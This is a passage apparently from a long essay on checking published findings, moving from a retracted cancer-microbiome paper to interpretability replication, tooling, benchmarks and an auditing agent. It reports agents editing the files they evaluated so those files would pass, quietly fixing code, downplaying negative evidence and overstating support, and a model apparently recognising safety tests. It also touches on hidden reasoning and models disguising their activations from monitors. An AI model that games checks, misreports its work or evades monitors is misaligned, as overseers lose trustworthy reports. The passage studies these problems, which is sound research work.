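The third case began with a 2020 paper in *Nature* by Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*. They searched for traces of microbes in DNA and RNA from 33 types of cancer, using data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. They reported distinctive mixtures of microbes for most major cancers, and trained classifiers that identified the type of cancer from them. Most of the classifiers were between 95% and 100% accurate.

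Certain bacteria and viruses cause cancer, but some of the microbes the classifiers relied on were implausible in a human body. The classifiers' best evidence for one cancer of the adrenal gland was a virus that infects shrimp. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the original data and found two separate errors.

The first was in how the team identified microbes. Almost all the DNA in a tumour sample is human, so the team discarded every fragment that matched a reference human genome. Matching is imperfect, so an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human fragments per sample remained. The team then compared the remainder with a database of microbial genomes. Many of those genomes were unfinished drafts containing stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial, and the database did not include the human genome. The best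 match for a leftover human fragment was therefore often a bacterium.

| Bacterium in bladder cancer samples | Average fragments, 2020 | Average fragments, reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

To confirm the cause, Gihawi and colleagues compared sequence fragments from one tumour with a database containing only *Streptococcus* genomes. About 1.43 million pairs of fragments matched, and 98.1% of the matches were human. When they added the human genome to the database, matches fell to 10,792. The matching software, Kraken, came from one of the critics' laboratories. It had worked as designed, but its results depended on the database.

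The other error arose when the team adjusted the counts to remove differences between batches. None of the 79 adrenal cancer samples contained any fragments of the shrimp virus, but after the adjustment 71 of them had the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 of the other samples had a value that low or lower. A classifier could therefore use this value to pick out 90% of the adrenal cancers. Gihawi and colleagues could not tell exactly where the adjustment went wrong, but suspected that it added information about the cancer type to the values.

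In their best test, they checked whether the method would find a signal in data that had none. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes for which every original count was zero, then ran the original team's classification code on the adjusted values. The typical classifier still found 94% of the tumours of its type and excluded 90% of the others. This is the same idea as testing an interpretability method on a network with random weights.

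Gihawi and colleagues posted a preprint on 31 July 2023. In February 2024, the original team defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. *Nature* asked outside experts to review both sides and retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024) reported that the paper had been cited 610 times and had been key to the founding of a biotech company.

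### Where the time went

| Claim | From publication to a detailed critique | From critique to outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Duke drug predictors | Weeks in private, about a year in print | Retraction about four years after the first report of errors |
| Mouse and human tissues | About half a year | New data from the original team; no agreement |
| Microbes in tumours | Over three years | Retraction after 11 months |

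At Duke, the critics found errors almost at once but could not get the people in charge to act on them. In the microbe case, nobody published a full reanalysis for three years, but readers and editors then accepted it fairly quickly. One likely reason is that Poore and colleagues had released their code and their counts from before and after the adjustment. Their critics could point to the step that turned zeros into a signal, whereas Baggerly and Coombes had to infer most of the steps and then defend their inferences.

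### A fixed record and a working model

A genomic dataset records measurements made once, including any noise and bias the laboratory introduced. A later analyst can correct for these only as far as the data allow. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man could conclude only that the original finding was "unwarranted", because they could not tell from the data what a better experiment would have found. Running one would require new tissue from people and mice.

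With a released model, a critic can usually run the missing experiment on the original network, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. The critic doesn't need tissue samples and faces almost no measurement noise, but poorly chosen prompts can still mislead as badly as a poor batch of samples.

Confounding also arises when researchers compare several models. For example, Stanford's retrained copies of GPT-2 small differ from the original in both seed and training text. Researchers can separate the two effects by training more networks, some with the same text and a new seed and others with the same seed and new text. This is expensive for large models, but it is possible and doesn't require finding new donors, as a genomics study might.

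Biologists have an advantage over interpretability researchers because they know a lot about what to expect. For example, a shrimp virus in a human tumour is an obvious warning that something is wrong. Nobody knows in advance which functions a network's attention heads should have, so an unusual one doesn't provide the same warning.

### One error in many studies

More than a dozen later studies had reused the tables from the 2020 microbe paper to look for further links, such as with breast cancer survival. All of them relied on the same faulty numbers, so they were not independent support, though readers could easily mistake them for it.

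If 12 studies each have an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 12 are wrong is about one in two million (0.3^12). But if they all depend on one table that has a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that they are all wrong because of it is 30%, and their agreement is not evidence that the table is right.

Each affected study also has to be corrected separately. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew a paper on predicting survival and drug response after they reanalysed their data with an updated pipeline and could not reproduce their results. According to the review *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, they withdrew it in 2025, a year after the original retraction. The journal iMeta attached an *Expression of Concern* (2024) to another paper while its authors reanalysed their data. Contaminated reference genomes are a wider problem.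 Gihawi and colleagues cite a survey that found more than two million contaminated entries in GenBank, the main public DNA database. Any study that matches fragments against those entries can make the same mistake, even with new samples.

Interpretability has the same weakness, because teams that share a sparse autoencoder or a software library also share its faults. Gihawi and colleagues exposed the faults in the microbe data by changing the database and running the pipeline on data with no signal. Both kinds of test are easy to run on a neural network.

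## Incentives to check published claims

Even a quick test that needs few resources may go unrun if nobody would benefit enough from running it. The people who could check a claim most easily often have the least reason to do so. Everyone who relies on a paper gains a little if somebody checks it, but the checker does all of the work.

### Who gains and who loses

Authors could check their own claims with the least effort, since they have the code and know which settings they tried. Their help also matters to outsiders. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) cites Edward Raff's attempt to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5% of them, and with 85% when the authors helped. But authors gain little from a check after publication. If the claim holds up, their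 standing barely changes, and if it fails, they lose credit. Either way, they have to answer questions, possibly about dozens of old papers.

A critic can benefit from exposing a serious flaw in a famous paper, but reporting smaller flaws is seldom worth the effort. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who discovered that a new training method had looked good only in comparison with a badly tuned rival method. The researcher said the field would not value a publication about this, and wrote it up only on Twitter.

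Reviewers are unpaid and have a few weeks per paper, which is rarely enough to find a deep error. Reviewers assigned a critique may not care about the criticised work or may have ties to its authors. Machine-learning conferences are also short of qualified reviewers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as a decade earlier.

Rerunning a well-known analysis is excellent training for a student but a poor way to build a publication record. Schaeffer and colleagues say from experience that failing to reproduce a famous lab's result can also cause "profound self-doubt".

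A laboratory that plans to use a technique has the strongest motive to check it, because it will bear the consequences of any mistake, but it has much less reason to publish what it finds. A reader of *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, an essay by Zephaniah Roe, suggested that AI companies probably replicate the safety techniques they adopt. Roe doubted this and pointed out that private replications would not help anyone outside the companies anyway.

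### Why a refinement is easier to publish

Suppose a student spends three months retesting a published circuit. If everything holds up, reviewers will ask what is new. If the circuit turns out to be wrong, the student has a new result but also a dispute with more senior people. The comfortable outcome is that the circuit is real but one group of heads does something nobody had noticed, because reviewers get a discovery and the original researchers keep most of their credit.

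The history of the indirect-object circuit fits this pattern. McDougall and colleagues presented copy suppression as a discovery about one attention head, and Zhang and colleagues combined a finding about the model's mistakes with a new way to evaluate circuits. Plain confirmations of the circuit mostly appear in papers about other topics, such as a software toolkit whose developers needed a known result to test it on.

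Attempts to repeat Jack Lindsey's introspection experiment on open models are another example. One researcher found no sign of introspection in Llama and reported it in a forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*. The post cites a 2026 paper by Lederman and Mahowald with a more interesting result. They found that large open models can detect that something is wrong without being able to identify the injected concept. This may also explain the failure on Llama, where the model had to name the concept to pass. Two attempts can't establish a general rule, and the paper was also the more thorough study.

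### How often authors release their code

Critics need the analysis code as well as the weights, so Hicksonmez's team measured how often authors release it at five leading conferences on machine learning and computer vision. They processed 55,377 papers from 2021 to 2025 in four steps:

1. Extract every web link from the paper.
2. Ask a small language model which link leads to the paper's own code.
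3. Try to download the code.
4. Ask the model whether the download contains code for training or testing, and whether it includes trained weights.

The table gives their counts as shares of the papers they processed:

| Conference | Any code, 2021 | Any code, 2024 | Any code, 2025 | Training code, 2024 | Training code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 39% | 46% | 44% | 43% | 39% |
| ICCV (2023 in place of 2024) | 42% | 48% | 41% | 46% | 35% |
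| ICLR | 48% | 53% | 53% | 49% | 47% |
| ICML | 31% | 44% | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| NeurIPS | 38% | 51% | 49% | 47% | 36% |

Hicsonmez and colleagues write that code sharing declined markedly in 2025 at all five conferences. That is true of training code, but the share of papers with any code hardly changed at ICLR and ICML.

These figures are rough. The team adjusted its instructions to the language model until the answers matched a human's on 100 papers, but it lacked the resources to estimate the error on the rest, and it suspects a slight overcount. The NeurIPS figures seem especially unreliable. The model marked 96% of NeurIPS papers in 2025 as having a code link, up from 73% two years earlier, but the program couldn't download anything from about two fifths of the 2025 links.

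The study did not count interpretability papers separately. Checking a circuit in GPT-2 small requires the analysis code but not the training code, so the "any code" columns are probably more relevant. They suggest that a critic who picks a paper at random has about an even chance of finding code to run. Authors have some incentive to share code, because papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average, although good papers may also be more likely to come with code.

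### Checking the numbers without the code

Hicsonmez and colleagues do not expect conferences to require code soon, so they propose requiring only experiment logs, the raw outputs, and a short script that turns those outputs into the published numbers. A reviewer would compare the logs with the paper and run the script, and the conference would display the verdict beside the paper. This is a much lighter version of the check that the American Economic Association's data editor performs. Five experienced reviewers tried the script check, which took about five minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one.

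For a circuit paper, the raw outputs could be the logit differences of the model and the circuit on every test sentence. A reviewer could use them to confirm Wang and colleagues' 87% score in minutes. The reviewer could also average the values differently and see the score change, which readers of the 2022 paper could not do without rerunning the model.

The check's proposers list several limits. Authors could forge the outputs, and honest authors may have leaked test data into training. Some researchers object to the whole approach. Chris Drummond has argued that reproducibility is not essential to science, that misconduct does little harm, and that technical requirements would narrow the range of papers conferences accept. His first point has some force in interpretability, where disputes are usually about a paper's explanation rather than its numbers.

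### A conference track for refutations

Journals can attach a correction to a paper or retract it. The large machine-learning conferences generally can't, because they have no permanent editors, and a paper's authors decide whether to correct it. Schaeffer and colleagues want these conferences to open a track for critiques, with its own reviewing standards. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is correct, substantive, constructive and significant. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it concerns.

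In one example close to interpretability, a paper in *Nature* and two prominent conference papers reported that networks trained to track their own position developed internal representations like those in mammalian brains. Schaeffer and others later showed that the researchers had built in these representations, inadvertently or otherwise, through subtle design choices, and that the task had not produced them. Nothing links the original papers to this critique, so their readers have no reliable way to learn of it.

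NeurIPS set a precedent in 2021 when it created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, on the grounds that researchers had too little incentive to publish such work. Appeals to volunteers have been less successful. A 2019 challenge to reproduce the 1,427 papers accepted at NeurIPS drew 173 submissions.

Schaeffer and colleagues discuss the danger that a track for refutations would reward overclaiming or petty attacks. Critics can also make honest mistakes. One team that refuted a defence against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model) later found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims.

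Mistaken refutations could be common, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose critics check 100 claims, of which 20 are wrong. They catch 14 of the 20 but also wrongly refute 8 of the 80 sound claims. If a track publishes only refutations, readers see 22, and more than a third are mistaken. If the original authors can respond first and expose 6 of the 8 false alarms, only 2 of the remaining 16 refutations are mistaken. The right of reply is therefore probably the most important detail of the proposal.

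The refutations and critiques track that Schaeffer and colleagues propose would do less for confirmations than for refutations. They welcome reproducibility studies but would judge submissions partly by how much they change the field's understanding, and a study that finds a circuit exactly as described changes it very little. Result-blind review, in which reviewers first judge a paper without seeing its results, would treat confirmations and refutations equally. Publishing a study in a dedicated track also doesn't ensure that people will read it. Economists have long had a prominent place to publish comments on papers, but they mostly cite the original papers without citing the comments.

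### Continuous review and shared guidelines

Lan and colleagues think that much of the useful checking in interpretability is too small for any paper. In one example, someone retested the indirect-object circuit with a stricter method called causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. The finding was posted in a comment under a blog post, with a note that the numbers were hard to interpret. Most people who use the circuit have probably never seen this result.

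One proposal is a public platform where researchers could post the results of checking published claims and continue each other's unfinished experiments. Each major claim would have a page showing which experiments and assumptions it depends on, so that if one failed, people would recheck the rest. The platform would record who contributed what, and researchers could show employers a portfolio of reviews, as programmers do with their public code. Over time, the community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines.

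This would work only if people used it, and Lan and colleagues say they have not yet recruited users. A portfolio is worth building only if employers look at it. They suggest voting as one way to filter contributions, but it could favour popular views over correct ones.

The best-known objection to guidelines is that interpretability is too young for them. Researchers still disagree about basic matters such as what to substitute for an ablated activation. A rule adopted in 2022 might have required average ablation and hidden how much the results depended on it. Lan and colleagues reply that their guidelines would be minimal and constantly open to revision, and that the field will be harder to organise later. That seems reasonable for rules such as "try the method on a random network", which don't favour any particular theory, but it is less convincing for rules about which measure to use.

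People may also mistake a completed checklist for rigour, as Lan and colleagues themselves warn. In their invented example, auditors examine a study of a medical model that flags possible heart attacks. The prompts and baselines are sound, and the main plots reproduce on new data, but the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When the auditors use the logit difference instead, several supposedly important components have almost no effect. The study would have passed a checklist that had no item about the choice of measure. Similarly, Lan and colleagues cite the reporting standard for microarrays as a model, but most of the articles that analysts later tested were not reproducible despite that standard.

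### Stating assumptions and plans in advance

Lin and Liu propose an easier step, which is for authors to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, such as the assumption that a patch does not activate a dormant pathway. Critics would then know exactly what to test. Without a stated assumption, they may have nothing to refute. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who complained that InstaHide's inventors called their method private without defining privacy, so nobody could ever show they had broken it. The claim "this head tracks sentiment" has the same weakness until its authors say what would count against it.

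Disclosures of assumptions could easily become boilerplate. An author can paste in a paragraph of standard assumptions without testing any of them, and a busy reviewer may accept the paragraph as evidence of care.

Pre-registration means publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis before running the experiment, so that researchers can't quietly change the hypothesis to fit the results. Mahale did this for the multiverse analysis of GPT-2 small. It is harder to enforce in interpretability than in medicine, where the patients' results do not exist when the plan is filed. Anyone can download GPT-2 small, try 20 analyses in an afternoon and then register the one that worked. Pre-registration would also suit exploratory work badly, because researchers often start without a specific hypothesis. It makes most sense for retests, where somebody else has already published the hypothesis. Committing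 to a pass mark in advance also makes it harder for a critic to exaggerate a failure.

### Paying people to replicate

These proposals would all reward checking indirectly, whereas Second Look Research pays people to do it. In the summer of 2026 it ran a fellowship at the University of Chicago's XLab in which, according to Roe, fellows replicated AI safety papers that other work depends on. Under Roe's *Principles*, the group would choose papers based on their influence, how much other research relies on them, how likely they seem to fail, how hard they are to replicate and how recent they are. Since the group favours papers that look vulnerable, the failure rate it finds won't be a fair estimate for the field.

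Fellows were to rebuild each experiment from the paper's description, compare the results, and then look for weaknesses such as a poor baseline or an effect limited to one model. Roe expected most papers to hold up with at most a few very minor problems. Roe compares hunting for bad papers to hunting for haunted houses, because anyone paid to find them will find them. If the group and the original authors cannot agree, the group attaches the authors' comments to its report.

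Much of the work concerns models' behavior rather than their internal workings. Second Look Research's *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* (2026) reports that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for GPT-5.5, a more capable model than those originally tested. The group also reran tests of whether models follow hints in a prompt and whether meaningless filler words allow hidden reasoning.

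One project was closer to interpretability. Lindsey had tested whether a model can control its internal activations when told to think, or not to think, about something. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* repeats the test on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models and treats the ability as general. The result is of practical use because a monitor that reads activations would be less reliable if models could disguise them.

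The fellows found that some code was incomplete, some used different settings from the paper, and some was not public. Writing up the results could take longer than the engineering. Now that the code works, the group estimates that rerunning a paper on a new model would cost between $0 and $5,000. That estimate excludes the labour of the first replication, which is the larger expense.

Second Look Research says others don't rerun published experiments because the work is "not incentivized" and unlikely to become a full publication, and because experienced researchers have better things to do. Its solution is to give the reruns to a trusted undergraduate, as a useful first job, and have someone senior read the results. Roe considered offering bounties instead, but the computing alone can cost thousands of dollars, which is a lot to risk for a prize.

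Other readers doubted the need. One suggested that important findings attract scrutiny anyway. Roe agreed that some do, but thought it bad practice to check them only after other research had been built on them. Another reader pointed out that new models may have been trained on the paper and recognise the experiment. This is a problem for behavioural tests on new models, but it does not affect GPT-2 small, which was trained before any of the papers about it were written.

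### Correction through practical use

Other researchers think the field should spend less effort reviewing explanations and more trying to use them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. The team now measures progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests meant to stand in for a real safety goal. According to the post, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works in a fairly similar way, although Lindsey finds such tasks more useful as a final check than as a guide during research.

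The DeepMind team's best evidence is its own experience improving sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It judged them by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations with few features. The scores improved, but the team says it learned little about whether autoencoders were useful. It learned more by testing whether classifiers built on the features coped better with unfamiliar data, as they should if the features are meaningful. They generally didn't, and the team moved most of its effort elsewhere. It could run this test and act on the result without persuading a reviewer or needing a special track.

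Practical use of interpretability can also expose a false result outside the field. In Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. Lindsey's team suspected that the model was recognising the tests. When the team subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

However, a tool can work for reasons other than the ones its makers give. Meng and colleagues edited facts in GPT models, yet Hase and colleagues found that success did not depend on editing the layer where tracing located the fact. Li and colleagues could change Othello-GPT's moves by altering a board representation that they wrongly believed was non-linear. In both cases, the method's success made a mistaken explanation look more credible. Similarly, the rise in bad behaviour in the Sonnet result would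 also follow if subtracting the direction had simply made the model less cautious, so the interpretation depends on controls with unrelated directions.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, acknowledges that usefulness and understanding are only loosely connected. He set out to find applications that would work despite a poor understanding of the model. He also says that deleting certain tokens did well on one of his tasks, so the task was easier than he had expected. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if researchers judge interpretability against simpler methods, the work that survives will be whatever improves the score, whether or not it produced understanding.

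*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* partly anticipates this. It warns that a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and then miss real deception. It also says that a proxy task can be a falsifiable prediction drawn from an explanation. Such predictions are the proxy tasks most likely to correct a mechanistic claim, provided that rival explanations predict something else. Changing a fact by editing layer 6 is a weak test of where the fact is stored, because edits to other layers work too. Predicting which facts the edit will fail to change is a much better test, and tracing failed it.

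A company that privately tries a published technique, finds that the explanation was wrong and drops it corrects only its own beliefs. DeepMind published its disappointing results with autoencoders, but a company under more commercial pressure might not. The next student to read the original paper would then start from the same mistake.

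## Tools and AI agents for rerunning analyses

People are more likely to check a finding if it takes an hour rather than a month. Shared software has reduced many interpretability experiments to a few lines of code, and in 2026 researchers tested an AI agent that reruns other people's analyses.

### What a rerun needs

Suppose someone wants to reproduce the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit in GPT-2 small. Besides the code, they need:

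- the exact weights, identified by file version and not just by the name "GPT-2"
- the version number of every software library the code uses, which programmers call pinning
- the test sentences, or the templates and seed that generate them
- intermediate results, such as the average activations that replaced the ablated heads and the logit difference for each sentence
- a record of which script, with which settings, produced each published number

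If a rerun gives a different result from the original analysis, a critic can find the first step at which the two runs differ only if the intermediate results from both are available.

Software versions are easy to neglect, but they can change an analysis's results even when the model's weights stay the same. Until recently, the developers of TransformerLens, a widely used library for reading and changing a model's activations, rewrote each family of models in their own code. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls any difference between these rewritten models and the originals "a latent source of bugs". Version 3, released in April 2026, instead runs the original code from Hugging Face, the platform that hosts most released models. It supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

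Version 2 of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights on loading by default to make its activations easier to interpret. These adjustments change some of the model's internal values but not its predictions. The new version's way of loading models skips them by default. Users should switch them back on if their analysis depends on them, according to the migration guide.

One of the adjustments can change the result of an ablation. An attention head may add a constant to its output whatever the text says, and version 2 moved these constants out of the heads into a total for the whole layer. Suppose a head outputs a constant 2 plus another 3 that depends on the sentence. Setting the head to zero removes 5 without the adjustment but only 3 with it. Two researchers could use the same weights, the same prompts and the same instruction to zero the head, and still get different results. (Replacing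 the output with its average would give both the same answer, because the average includes the constant.)

Old code still runs in version 3, but Larson, who took over as the main maintainer in February 2026, plans to remove the old loader in the next major version. After that, anyone rerunning a paper from 2023 will need to know which version it used. Few people maintain this software, although many papers depend on it.

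### Shared computers and ready-made features

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, far more than a laptop has. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for researchers to experiment on such models without loading them on their own computers. A researcher writes an experiment with the NNsight library, which records what to read or change at each point in the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) then runs those instructions on a shared copy of the model already loaded on its machines. The same code can run on a small model locally or a very large one remotely.

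According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University developed the service with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and access is free. In 2026 NDIF offers Llama 3.1 405B, among other models, and can load further models and checkpoints on request. This would have helped the researcher who tested introspection on that same Llama model and had the resources to try only two concepts on a compressed copy. NDIF hosts only open models, so researchers can't use it to check claims about Claude. Changes to a shared service can also break old experiments. When NDIF upgraded its servers in February 2025, users had to update NNsight before they could run anything remotely.

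Training sparse autoencoders for every layer of a model also takes a lot of compute. Google DeepMind has released ready-made ones for its Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. The team trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, because doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples such a transcoder's size.

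The team also trained copies with different random seeds for one combination of settings at four layers of each model. Researchers can use these to test whether a feature recurs or is an accident of one training run. Outsiders may have to do more of this work themselves, because basic research on autoencoders is no longer a priority for the team, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

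Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up such features without installing anything. Each feature has a permanent page showing the passages that activate it most, and visitors can test it on their own sentences or use it to steer the model. A reader who doubts a paper's description of a feature can try a counterexample in about a minute. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, January 2026) reports more than 64 million features from Gemma Scope 2 alone. Neuronpedia has since added autoencoders that outsiders trained for newer models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. It also offers attribution graphs built with circuit-tracer.

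### A benchmark for methods

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares interpretability methods on the same four tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The benchmark includes the first two because researchers had studied them heavily and the other two because researchers had not. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and a small transformer trained to use a known circuit. All methods use the same pairs of original and altered prompts, and the final scores come from a private test set, which for the indirect object task contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

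One half of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. To avoid rewarding a lucky choice of circuit size, Mueller and colleagues have each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a share *k* of the connections, the main score is

$$\text{distance} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

which they approximate from the ten sizes. A perfect method scores 0. Suppose that randomly chosen connections have a faithfulness of 0 until half of the model is included, and that faithfulness then rises in a straight line to 1. The distance is 0.5 for the first half and 0.25 for the second, or 0.75 in total. The random circuits in the benchmark actually scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

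For the transformer with a known circuit, the score is the probability that a method ranks a connection from the real circuit above one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows some of the results for indirect objects:

| Method | Distance, GPT-2 small | Distance, Qwen 2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
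| Fast approximation from gradients | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| The same, averaged over several steps between the two prompts | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

The fourth method did best on average across tasks and models. Patching every connection did surprisingly badly on Qwen and on the known circuit, given that the other methods are supposed to be substitutes for it that need less compute. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is so slow, and because it measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

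Another weakness is that the distance score gives little weight to small circuits, which are the ones researchers can read. Circuits with more than half of the model's connections determine half of the score, while those with less than 1% determine only 1% of it. A method could therefore be much better than other methods at finding small circuits and hardly move up the leaderboard.

The other half of the benchmark tests methods for finding where a model stores a specific intermediate result. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, but adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If a researcher has found where a model stores the carried digit, copying its contents from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, the method Makelov's and Wu's teams disagreed about, performed best overall. For the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice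 question in Gemma 2, it succeeded 79% of the time on average across layers, compared with 56% for selected neurons and 48% for selected autoencoder features. Autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons.

This result is less decisive than it seems, because distributed alignment search trains its directions to do well on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. A high score also doesn't rule out the problem Makelov and colleagues raised, in which a patch works through a pathway that is normally inactive.

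### Why a leaderboard does not check papers

A high position on the leaderboard means that a method tends to find parts of a model that matter. The score doesn't depend on what anyone says those parts do, so the 2022 indirect-object circuit would score the same with every head's role mislabelled. Averaging over ten circuit sizes also makes it harder to judge any one circuit. Mueller and colleagues did this deliberately because they wanted to compare methods.

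No method reliably found the carried digit, and in Gemma 2 all the results were at chance. These low scores are hard to interpret because the methods may have failed, or the models may add numbers without carrying. The second half of the benchmark leaves out every example that the model gets wrong, so it could not reveal the kind of gap that Zhang and colleagues found in the 2022 circuit.

Building the benchmark involved checking some published claims. Mueller and colleagues repeated an experiment from an appendix to the 2022 paper, which had found that the four S-inhibition heads carry both the position of the repeated name and the name itself, and then tried to separate the two signals. When they assigned each head only one signal, the best split assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name to 8.10, but splitting the signals within heads worked better. This refines the 2022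 claim, though readers looking for corrections probably wouldn't search a benchmark paper.

### MechEvalAgent

*The Story is Not the Science*, from February 2026, describes MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that researchers at the University of Chicago and Carnegie Mellon University built to check particular analyses. It runs on Anthropic's Claude Code. The team tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. People had written only ten of them, and another AI agent had produced the other 20. Ten of those 20 tried to repeat known findings, and the rest answered open questions such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

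MechEvalAgent works through a list of yes-or-no questions in three areas:

- Coherence: do the conclusions match the recorded results, did the researchers follow their plan, and did they justify their choices and report uncertainty?
- Reproducibility: does each block of code run and do what it should? Can a fresh session of the agent, which has the plan and code but not the report, get results within 5% of the original?
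- Generality: does the finding hold for at least one example on a new model and one new piece of data, and does any new method work on a similar task?

One human expert evaluated each piece of research with the same list. The agent and the experts agreed on more than 80% of the answers. When the agent could read the code but not run it, or could read only the report, agreement fell to about 45%.

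The agent caught 67 of the 87 problems the experts found and reported 51 more. If all 51 are real, the agent found 118 of the 138 known problems, and the experts found 63% of them. The experts rated the agent's judgements over 4.7 out of 5. But there were only three experts, all from the team that built the agent, and only one reviewed each project. The counts are also uncertain, because an appendix gives an average of 4.57 additional problems per project, which would make 137 additional problems rather than 51.

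Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. Only a third of the projects were human work, and the scoring also makes failures likely. The team ran each evaluation three times and counted a question as failed if any run failed it. Suppose a flawless project faces ten questions, and the agent wrongly fails each one 5% of the time. Over three runs, the chance of at least one failure is

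$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

if the mistakes are independent. Some of the questions are also minor, such as whether the code repeats itself. The agent and the experts agreed on that one only 30–40% of the time.

### Failed checks and false findings

One of the human-written projects studied how language models keep track of what characters in a story believe. MechEvalAgent could not run one of the project's notebooks because the file was missing its closing brackets. A reader would have to repair the file before rerunning that experiment, but the error is not evidence about how models track beliefs.

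In another case, the research agent tried to repeat the work on indirect objects in GPT-2 small. It wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the expected circuit, although the circuit it found kept −4.2% of the model's performance. Here the evidence did contradict the conclusion, but the conclusion was roughly right, since many other experiments support the 2022 circuit. The research agent probably remembered the published answer and ignored its own results.

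A check can also fail because the rerun gives a better result than the original. When the research agent studied how GPT-2 small predicts acronyms, it reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit. MechEvalAgent got 0.72, which was outside the 5% limit. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the full set gave a higher correlation.

A project can pass every check even if its interpretation is wrong. Meng and colleagues' work on editing facts was among the human-written projects, and Hase and colleagues had disputed its interpretation but not its numbers.

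### Agents that change what they are testing

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was evaluating so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. It also sometimes changed code while copying it, or ran selected functions instead of the whole script. These lapses are worse than ordinary errors because they hide problems in the original work. If an agent fixes a bug without saying so and then reports that the code works, the bug stays in the published version and readers have a new reason to trust that version.

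The team restricted the agent's access to files, tracked every change and had a separate agent compare the results. Stricter instructions removed most, but not all, of the problem. It would be safer to give the agent a disposable copy of the project and compare every file with the original afterwards.

The agent also tended to choose a pass when a question was ambiguous, and it sometimes played down negative evidence. Counting any failure in three runs as a failure partly offsets this bias but produces more false alarms. Newer agents may be less biased, but they may also have memorized more published circuits.

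### One bug in many papers

An agent that reruns a paper's code with the paper's own software will also reproduce any bug in that software. TransformerLens' *Releases* lists a change in version 2.8.1 to "set correct rotary base for Llama-3.1 series". The rotary base affects how a model represents the distance between tokens, so anyone who had loaded Llama 3.1 with the wrong value was studying a slightly different model from the one Meta released. Another entry in the TransformerLens change log reads "Match Huggingface GPT2 implementation *exactly*", so the two libraries' versions of GPT-2 had evidently differed in some way.

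Neither entry shows that a published result is wrong, but papers that used a faulty version would share its error, just as the cancer studies that reused one table of microbe counts shared the errors in that table.

The best protection against software errors is to repeat an analysis with independently written software. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes a new library that now runs Neuronpedia's services. Its developers compared its output with that of other libraries on more than 50 models, found several incorrect outputs in the others, and published the comparison scripts. The same check would be useful before any large audit, because it takes little work and one discrepancy could affect hundreds of papers.

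### The cost of checking 100 papers

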